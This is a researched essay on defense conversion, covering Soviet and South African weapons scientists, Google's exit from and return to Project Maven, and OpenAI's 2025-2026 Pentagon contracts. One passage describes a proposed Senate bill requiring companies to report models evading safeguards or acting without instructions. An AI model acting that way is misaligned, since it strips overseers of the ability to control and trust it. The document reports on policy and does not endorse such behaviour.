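The Energy Department accepted GAO's recommendations. It described the spending at American laboratories as start-up costs and thought GAO had paid too much attention to jobs, because the initiative was also supposed to help Russia shrink its weapons complex. Russia's first deputy minister of atomic energy had expected about 65 percent of the money to reach Russia and asked what had happened to it. He added that the slow progress strengthened some Russian officials' suspicion that the Americans really wanted access to weapons data. Congress told the department to spend no more than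 49 percent of the initiative's 2001 money in the United States. The initiative ended in 2006, when the agreement with Russia expired.

Another Energy Department program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, had started in 1994. It paired former Soviet institutes with American companies, which signed cooperative research and development agreements with the national laboratories and shared the costs. The department said the program had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and had helped create 2,790 private-sector jobs.

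GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payment records for 97 projects. Of the 6,453 people paid, 3,472, or 54 percent, had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in payments. The participants included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Auditors also visited a Russian institute that an American laboratory official believed was supporting former biological weapons scientists. The Russian project leader told them that the institute had never worked on biological weapons, and the department canceled the project.

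The department disputed the general picture, saying its records for all projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and that these participants had received most of the money. It gave little weight to what institute staff told auditors about their past, and said projects sometimes needed younger scientists to succeed and to attract older ones. GAO had chosen its projects by judgment and warned that the results did not apply to the whole program, so the department could have been right about the program as a whole. But it would have had difficulty proving this, because the Russian government would not provide résumés and the organizations that paid the scientists mostly relied on the institutes to certify who had worked on weapons.

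GAO and the department also disagreed about whether the program was still useful. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes GAO interviewed said the money helped them hire and keep younger scientists. Many worried about losing people to the United States and Western Europe, and a senior Russian atomic official said his country's scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk. GAO took this as evidence that the program had drifted from its purpose. The department answered that only one of the institutes GAO had visited still did weapons work. It also rejected GAO's call to reassess the program because it thought a reassessment had already been done.

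### South Africa's bombs and Libya's order

South Africa had a far smaller nuclear program than the Soviet Union and closed it by choice. It had built six nuclear bombs by the time President F. W. de Klerk took office in 1989 and decided to give them up. Staff had dismantled the bombs by the middle of 1991, when South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. De Klerk told the public about the program in 1993. Engineers and firms with experience of the country's nuclear industry were still in business after the bombs were gone.

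In the late 1990s Libya was buying equipment for a secret nuclear weapons program through a network led by A. Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb. Part of the order went to South Africa. In February 2004 Khan publicly described how he had supplied nuclear technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran (Mail & Guardian, 2006).

The contact there was Gerhard Wisser, a German who ran a company called Krisch Engineering. According to DW, a client paid him one million euros to find a South African firm to build a large system of pipework. Wisser and his Swiss employee, Daniel Geiges, soon realized that the drawings were for a uranium enrichment plant. Wisser gave the job to an old friend, Johan Meyer, whose firm, Tradefin Engineering, was near Johannesburg. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that Meyer had worked in South Africa's own enrichment program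 in the 1980s. Wisser described his own government contracts in a 1984 application for a gun license, which is among the court papers in the Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents*.

The work lasted from 1999 to 2003, according to the charges listed by the National Prosecuting Authority (2007). The equipment never reached Libya. Libya's program came to light in 2003, and investigators found the equipment at Tradefin the following year. Police arrested Meyer in September 2004. He soon agreed to testify against Wisser and Geiges, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him.

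The men differed in how much they admitted knowing. Meyer said he had known that the system was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said he had not known it was for Libya. Wisser maintained that until mid-2003 he had thought he was working for Pakistan, and that he had never suspected a weapons program. In September 2007 he pleaded guilty to seven counts connected with Libya and Pakistan. He received a total of 18 years, according to a US embassy cable published by Scoop as *AQ Khan Trial*, but Oneindia (2007) reported that the prison sentence was suspended and that he would serve house arrest. Expatica (2008) reported that Geiges, who was seriously ill with cancer, received a suspended sentence of 13 years that year.

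The plea agreement replaced a trial that could have lasted three years and included very sensitive evidence about Khan's network, according to the Mail & Guardian. Much of what the public knows about the men's motives therefore comes from people who were bargaining for lighter sentences. Their technical roles are better established because investigators had the equipment and drawings, and the International Atomic Energy Agency helped them work out what the equipment was for.

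In South Africa, Khan's network bought manufacturing skill and contacts. It did not need the country's bomb designs or designers. Meyer's years in the enrichment program had probably given him tacit knowledge that an ordinary metalworking firm lacked, and Wisser knew whom to ask.

### Project Coast

The apartheid government also ran a secret chemical and biological weapons program, Project Coast, from 1981 to 1993. According to *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* (Gould, 2006), it developed incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for South African troops in Angola. A single military doctor, Wouter Basson, led the program and reported to a committee of senior officers.

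Much of the research took place in front companies, which looked like private businesses but which the military funded. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* describes how the program drew in professors, doctors, veterinarians and university laboratories. The two main companies were Delta G Scientific, which did chemical work, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, which did biological work. In the early 1990s the military privatized both, and some of their managers became owners. The state gave up control of the laboratories while their staff still had the knowledge and, in at least one case, some of the material.

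Daan Goosen, Roodeplaat's first director, had kept bacterial samples. The Washington Post reported in 2003 that he had offered them to the FBI through intermediaries the year before, in return for $5 million and permission for a group of associates and relatives to settle in the United States. The Americans did not buy them, and the South African authorities learned of the offer. Goosen had at least approached a government that wanted to keep such material out of circulation, but nobody had stopped him from keeping it for years after the program closed.

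*Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), a United Nations study based on interviews and evidence from Basson's criminal trial, treats the program as a warning about weapons research without adequate supervision. The court acquitted Basson in 2002, and much about the program is still uncertain. *Verification and Transparency* (Rappert and Gould) argues that other countries came to trust South Africa's commitment to the ban on biological weapons for reasons that had little to do with how much the country disclosed.

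### Pay, supervision and employment

Low pay was the main worry of the 1990s, but it only partly explains these cases. Soviet scientists lived through more than two years of economic collapse before the ISTC opened in 1994, and few seem to have sold secrets in that time. Wisser had a functioning company and took the Libyan job for a large fee. Goosen also wanted far more money than a research grant would have paid him. The grants may have helped some desperate people stay honest, but they could not match what a customer willing to pay a million euros offered.

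The South African pattern is a better guide to AI labs than the Russian one. Engineers who leave an AI lab's military projects are unlikely to fall into poverty, so any temptation would more likely come from a lucrative contract.

Many Russian scientists also had non-financial reasons to refuse. In earlier interviews, Gerber had found a strong sense of duty to the country, and most respondents in the 2002-03 survey approved of controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad. But this sense of duty was weaker among younger scientists. In one of Gerber and Ball's focus groups with physicists, participants compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever work clients will pay for.

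Supervision seems to have mattered at least as much as pay. In 1992 Russian security officers stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport before they could fly to North Korea. It was also hard for foreigners to approach people who lived in the closed cities. South Africa had laws against exporting nuclear equipment, and Geiges was convicted under them. But Tradefin was an ordinary private workshop, and the authorities raided it only after Libya's program had come to light.

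Keeping scientists employed at weapons institutes made it easier for the state to watch them, but it also kept their weapons skills in use. In South Africa, Nelson Mandela's government accepted that trade-off in 1995 when it put Basson back on the military payroll as a doctor, partly to keep an eye on him. He had traveled to Libya after Project Coast ended, which alarmed American and British officials. Wisser and Meyer received no such offer. They were businessmen, so a grant for laboratory scientists or a state job would probably not have reached them.

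## Google's exit from Project Maven and its return to military work

Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of its employees objected. The Pentagon still wanted to pay for the work, whereas Soviet weapons scientists lost theirs because the money ran out. Other companies carried on with the project, and by 2026 Google had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks with a far more capable product.

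### What Maven was for

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved Maven in April 2017 because American drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, told a Stanford class taught by Blank and others that analysts stared at screens for twelve hours a shift and still fell behind. The military's own laboratories had nothing ready to use. Advisers pointed out to Shanahan's team that YouTube handled huge amounts of video every day, so the team went to commercial companies.

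Maven's software used computer vision. Engineers showed a model many images in which people had labeled objects such as vehicles, and the model learned to mark similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that special operators in Somalia received the first algorithms at the end of 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later found that the software could sometimes help, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

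Shanahan insisted in 2019 that Maven was "not a weapons project." But *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from a book based on more than 200 interviews, reports that Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day, and his backers wanted to use AI for targeting from the start. Manson told The Wire China that for several years they avoided the word "targeting" even in internal discussions. Shanahan's description may have fit the software of 2018, which marked objects on video, but the employees who protested had a more accurate view of where the project was heading.

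### The protest and the AI principles

Google began work on Maven in late 2017 and kept its role quiet until journalists revealed it in March 2018. Managers told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Leaked documents then showed that senior executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defense contracts, according to The Intercept (2019).

Employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. According to TechSpot, more than 4,600 people signed the letter and at least 13 resigned. On June 1, 2018, Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

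Pichai published a set of AI principles a week later. Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause "overall harm," unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
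- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The principles were less than the employees had asked for. Google could still work on surveillance that broke no international norm, and the principles might have permitted Maven itself, since Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to help analysts watch video. Google also reserved the right to change the list. Udayavani reported that Pichai also promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

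### Who took over the work

Project Maven kept using Google's algorithms after Google left. The military used them in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and a startup called Xnor.ai then maintained them. Apple bought Xnor in early 2020 and stopped its work for Maven. The purchase did more to take the software away from the military than the protest at Google had.

Google kept some ties to Project Maven. Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told employees in early 2019 that an unnamed company taking over the work would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. He said the arrangement had passed Google's internal ethics review.

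Several companies shared the rest of the project. Anduril, a defense startup, had a Maven contract by March 2019, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). News of Palantir's involvement came out that December. But in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson (2023) doubts that these two simply replaced Google, because procurement records show that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for Maven work. Manson also names Amazon and Microsoft as the companies that produced the AI.

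Palantir gained the most from Google's departure. Cukor wanted a single screen on which soldiers could combine video, maps, intelligence and the algorithms' detections. Manson thinks Cukor would have preferred Google to build it, but he never got the team he wanted there. He pressed Palantir to build it instead, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had been winding down, and one member of the project said Maven "brought Palantir back to life." Google's exit therefore moved work toward a company that depended more on government customers, as General Electric's sale of its aerospace division had.

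### How Maven grew

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020, and used it to help Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022. Engineers had trained the algorithms mostly on desert footage, and in snow their accuracy at first fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The team collected new satellite images and had the suppliers retrain the models. By May 2022 the corps was regularly sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets, and on its busiest day it sent 267.

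The Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defense budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). More than 100,000 people were using it by September, a Pentagon official said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

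When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, its forces hit over 1,000 targets on the first day, in an opening assault almost twice as large as the one on Iraq in 2003. Dzieza (2026) attributes the faster pace to AI systems, chiefly Maven. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the program, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that adding large language models had raised it to five thousand. The agency has an interest in Maven's success, and these figures measure speed, not whether the military chose the right targets.

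### Whether the exit slowed the military down

One member of the Maven team argued that ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the Pentagon in putting AI on its drones. Maven played no part in that strike, and better software might have spotted the children near the car. But the main error was mistaking an aid worker for a bomber, and software that detects people and vehicles would not necessarily have corrected that.

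Google's exit probably caused some delay. The team had to find new suppliers, and it lost the company Cukor most wanted for the interface. But much of what slowed Maven had little to do with Google. Soldiers distrusted the software, volunteers labeled images so badly that the team had to hire companies to do the work, and the models failed in unfamiliar terrain. Maven still reached more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest. Nobody has published an estimate of the delay, and the program's classified budget makes it hard to produce one.

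At the time, Pentagon officials worried more about what other companies would do. Engadget (2018) reported that Work said he was "alarmed" by Google's decision. General James Holmes, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, feared that other companies would stay away too. Shanahan called the episode a canary in a coal mine. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) reported that he thought Google and the military had lost control of the story partly because Google had not been open with its employees.

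The Pentagon then tried to make military AI more acceptable to engineers. It set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under Shanahan and gave it humanitarian missions first, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Technology companies responded to the revolt at Google by creating separate units for government work, which hired many veterans. Older companies, including Raytheon, had used such divisions throughout the Cold War. Separating military work this way makes another revolt less likely, because fewer of the people who might object are involved.

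### The return

Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, in October 2018. Fortune (2018) observed that the withdrawal seemed to fit the new principles. But Google lacked some of the security certifications the work required, so it might have lost anyway.

Just over a year later, Walker told a conference on AI and national security that the decision to leave Maven was about "a discrete contract." Google still ruled out weapons, but it was already working for the Pentagon on cybersecurity, healthcare, business automation and deepfake detection, and was seeking certifications to handle classified data.

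In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from denying the service to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for the cloud program that replaced JEDI. Poulson found that Google had also won a small contract to sell the Pentagon and the Army National Guard AI for processing aerial imagery. This looked much like Maven's original task, though its military use was unclear.

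Google dropped its exclusions on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and senior vice president James Manyika explained the new principles without mentioning the dropped promises. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead it, and that democracies should win. They wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security."

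Google kept its commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it replaced the list of forbidden uses with a case-by-case judgment of whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It also said it would consider whether a customer needed custom research or only widely available technology. That distinction matters because a general-purpose model can serve a military customer with little or no custom work.

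Google's Gemini models were on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, when it opened that December. The portal grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that experts did not consider this language enforceable. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

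### Why the second protest failed

Employees kept objecting, and in the spring of 2025 about 300 of DeepMind's London staff sought to join a trade union, partly because of the dropped pledge and Google's work for Israel. But at a DeepMind meeting in January 2026, vice president Tom Lue said the company was "leaning more" into national security work.

When news of the classified deal leaked, about 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. Organizers said the signers included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and other senior staff, according to techyes' *Google ai pentagon classified letter* (2026). The employees warned that otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them." The letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, less than a quarter of the 2018 total, though Google had more than doubled in size since then.

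Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and later left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying senior colleagues and proposing his own framework, which he says Google never evaluated. Turner says Hassabis insisted that the company's principles "haven't changed." *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June. In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) described the departure of Sofia Liguori, who had worked on making power grids more efficient. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind employees who had resigned or were about to.

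None of this stopped the deal, and Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. Google made only one clear concession. Breese reports that in November, Liguori helped force the company to reverse course on gagging former employees.

Some of the reasons lie in the labor market. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that Google had shut down mailing lists and an internal social network that employees had used to organize. Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms, and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing them.

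The product had also changed. In 2018 an engineer who objected to Maven could ask for a different project, but anyone who improves Gemini now may also be improving a military tool. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan he feared that things he had worked on might harm people, with too little oversight. He also said many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it. Shanahan had partly blamed the first revolt on similar silence, but in 2026 it seems to have helped Google avoid a larger revolt.

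### Was it conversion?

When Google left Project Maven, it faced almost none of the costs that made conversion hard for arms makers. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $111 billion in 2017, so the $9 million contract was less than 0.01 percent of a year's revenue. Even the $250 million a year that executives hoped for would have been about 0.2 percent.

Google also retained its capacity for military work at no extra cost. The engineers who understood image recognition had plenty of civilian work, and advertising revenue paid for better models every year. Google had more to offer the military in 2025 than when it left, whereas Ingalls had struggled to keep its shipyard going between Navy orders. Google was supplying the Pentagon's new portal ten months after dropping the weapons exclusion. Security certifications took longer, but Google had been working on them since at least 2019.

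Kraus is inclined to think the exit achieved little. Google's algorithms still went to Afghanistan, Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place, and Google returned to military work. The other reading is that the protest established a norm. For more than six and a half years Google publicly refused to build AI for weapons, which gave employees a written promise to hold managers to. The Pentagon had to explain itself to engineers and look for suppliers who wanted the work. Holmes's fear that others would follow Google suggests he took the norm seriously.

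The evidence for a norm of restraint is fairly good within Google and weak outside it. Amazon and Microsoft did not adopt Google's restraint, and Palantir built a business on the work Google declined. Even at Google, the principles may have prevented fewer contracts than they appeared to, since the company was seeking more military work by 2019 and lacked some of the certifications it needed to get it. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, so managers could withdraw it by publishing a blog post.

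Google's exit mostly changed who supplied Maven. It may have delayed the project somewhat, but it did not keep the capability from the military, because several companies could already provide image recognition. A refusal would matter more if the company had a model that no competitor could match and did not leave a working copy behind.

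## OpenAI and the Pentagon contracts of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started with a ban on all military use and dropped it in stages as it looked for government customers. Google, by contrast, already had a Pentagon contract when it promised not to build AI for weapons. By September 2026, soldiers were using ChatGPT on Maven, the project Google had left, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, whose remarks Vincent reported.

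### From a ban to a contract

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company then removed "military and warfare" without announcing it, during a rewrite meant to make the page clearer. The new policy still prohibited users from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA.

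Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, pointed out that the narrower ban would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. The old ban may not have restricted much either, since OpenAI declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

Unlike the arms makers of the 1990s, AI companies sought new customers while their existing business was growing quickly. But *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reported that they were also spending enormous sums and needed to show investors a return. Defense work had become more respectable in Silicon Valley. OpenAI could also reach the Pentagon indirectly through Microsoft, its largest investor, which had won approval to offer OpenAI's models to defense agencies on its cloud service.

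In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, the defense startup that had taken on some of the Maven work. The two companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that anti-drone systems could "detect, assess and respond" to attacks in real time, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Because the targets were unmanned aircraft, the project was easier to reconcile with a ban on weapons than Maven would have been, although a system that responds to an attack is at least close to being a weapon.

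### The prototype contracts

OpenAI won its first large Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, in June 2025. The Pentagon described the work as prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" meaning office work), while OpenAI wrote about helping military families get health care, examining purchasing data and defending computer networks. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons (*'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025).

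On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's. The office expected the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision (CDAO, 2025).

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, and the total was still about $2 million in a procurement record last updated in March 2026 (HigherGov, *HQ08832590012*). The record might not include classified or later funding. It also shows that the Pentagon extended the contract from one year to two.

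The contract is a flexible agreement like those the Technology Reinvestment Project used. It exempts OpenAI from the government's cost accounting standards, so the company could take on the military customer without changing how it kept its books. Older companies had kept military work in separate divisions partly because it required special accounting.

The public learned few details until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through a lawsuit. According to the article, under all four contracts the Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would provide their best models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief officials on how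 their models performed and where the technology was heading.

Engineers and policy experts from each company would also join military staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation. The companies agreed to forecast the risks of their future models so that new capabilities would not surprise the Pentagon. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries used AI.

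Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thought the documents showed a much closer collaboration than the public had known. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who works at the AI Now Institute, objected mainly to the risk forecasts. She saw a conflict of interest in asking companies to assess the dangers of their own products, and wanted independent assessments.

The Pentagon needed the expertise. Mullins had blamed some of its earlier buying problems on the loss of skilled buyers, and these contracts gave it access to the sellers' knowledge. But a company that comments on its customer's strategy can steer the customer toward what it sells. The documents are heavily redacted and record what the parties agreed to do, so they don't show how many briefings and exercises took place.

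### The February agreement and its limits

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic had just collapsed over the limits Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the OpenAI deal "definitely rushed."

The next day the company published a defense of the deal. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, the company listed three uses it would not allow:

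- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens

OpenAI said it would enforce these limits partly by running the models only in the cloud and not on "edge devices," meaning hardware, such as a drone, that runs the model itself. It would also control its own "safety stack," the layers of software that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke it.

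The contract permits "all lawful purposes," an any-lawful-use term that lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, but OpenAI said that other clauses and its technical controls protected its three limits. One clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). The Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

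OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The wording it published only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems, but the sentence about human control mentions law, regulation and policy without a date.

The restriction to the cloud is a stronger safeguard because it does not depend on how anyone interprets a rule. A drone that loses its connection cannot use a model in a data center. But the model can still help people choose targets, and none of OpenAI's three limits forbids that. In June 2025 the company had ruled out any use of its models to develop or use weapons, but the limits it announced eight months later covered no weapons except autonomous ones.

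The surveillance clause drew the most criticism, and OpenAI announced new wording on March 2. The new text barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, which the Pentagon understood to rule out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report the next day that the two sides had not yet signed the revision.

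Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberately." When American agencies monitor foreigners, they also collect a great deal of information about Americans, which the government considers legal. *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), published by The Intercept, quotes a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI calling the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card." Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance to compile dossiers from commercial databases with a model. Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is neutral. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract.

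OpenAI did not release the contract language. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security work, told one critic that she had no obligation to share it. She also claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze commercially available data on a large scale, although a 2022 government report describes the Pentagon acquiring such data.

According to Fortune (2026), Altman told employees before the deal that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own safety stack. A few days later he told them that Hegseth had the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology. Both statements can be true if OpenAI decides what its model will answer and the Pentagon decides what to do with the answers. Screening software would probably catch an explicit request to spy on a named American. It would be less likely to catch a request for patterns in a table of phone locations, because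 the table may not show whose phones they are.

The documents released in September confirm part of OpenAI's account. An amendment dated February 27 allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings," including the commands that run military operations. It also has a section titled "System Oversight," which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the difference is only weak evidence that OpenAI got better terms.

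### A model that rarely refuses

The documents also raised doubts about how much control over refusals the Pentagon had been willing to leave to OpenAI. One version of the contract, P00003, lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates." Commercial models refuse some requests on safety grounds. Biddle found, for example, that the public version of ChatGPT would not help rank people as targets for drone strikes.

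OpenAI said it had never agreed to this language. A spokesperson said the document was an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had taken it out. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company.

Some evidence suggests that the document with the clause was the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both parties on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version numbered P00003 that day. The government's lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. The government promised to send the correct one but gave no date.

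The signature does not settle the question, because a draft and a final version could both have carried the number P00003. The firm denials from both parties are some evidence, since a court case could expose a false one. But these two parties also have the most to lose from the clause, and neither produced the text that would have settled the dispute. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

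Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for such a model, or at least drafted a request for one. It wanted to change a safety feature of a product that OpenAI also sells to the public, whereas an ordinary arms buyer asks for changes to a product that only armies use. OpenAI could meet such a request by building a separate military version and leaving the civilian one alone, but its staff would then be maintaining two standards for when a model should refuse.

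### Eight companies and any lawful use

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It added an eighth company, Oracle, a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, permitted "lawful operational use." The department also promised to avoid "vendor lock," in which a customer cannot easily leave a supplier.

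Michael justified having several suppliers by saying that the Pentagon had been relying on a single model, Anthropic's, and would have been stuck if that model had fallen behind its competitors. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon also lost less by refusing any one company's conditions.

Supporters of the any-lawful-use term think an elected government should decide how its army fights, within the law, without a software supplier having a veto. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, partly agrees. She worries about private companies making wartime decisions that are a state's responsibility, including what safeguards limit the military's use of AI. Warren objected that the law has large gaps. It allows the Pentagon to buy Americans' personal data in bulk and does not ban autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay within the law would still permit both.

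Warren sent Hegseth ten questions on July 6 and asked for answers by July 20. She wanted the full text of all eight agreements and an explanation of any differences between them. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms it had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and how it checked targeting information produced by AI. She had received no details about the contracts in response to an earlier letter in March.

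Hegseth does not appear to have answered the July letter publicly. Two months later, The Intercept's lawsuit produced a redacted copy of the OpenAI amendment, which partly answered one of the letter's questions.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill by two other senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who could access their model weights, report the theft of weights within 72 hours, and report worrying behavior by their models, such as evading safeguards or acting without instructions, within seven days of finding it to be serious. Whether the bill would cover OpenAI's 2025 contract could depend on how officials measured its value, since the contract has a ceiling of $200 million but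 the public record shows about $2 million committed.

The bill would give the Pentagon more information about the companies, but it would do less to help Warren learn what the Pentagon was doing with the models.

### How dependent OpenAI is on the Pentagon

A two-year contract with a $200 million ceiling is worth at most $100 million a year on average. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is what it would take in over a year at its recent pace, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A more cautious estimate is $40 billion, four times the $10 billion that OpenAI took in between July and September, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

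| Measure | Contract value per year | Company revenue per year | Defense dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the award in June 2025, over one year | $200 million | $10 billion | 2% |
| Ceiling over two years, November 2026 pace | $100 million | $50 billion | 0.2% |
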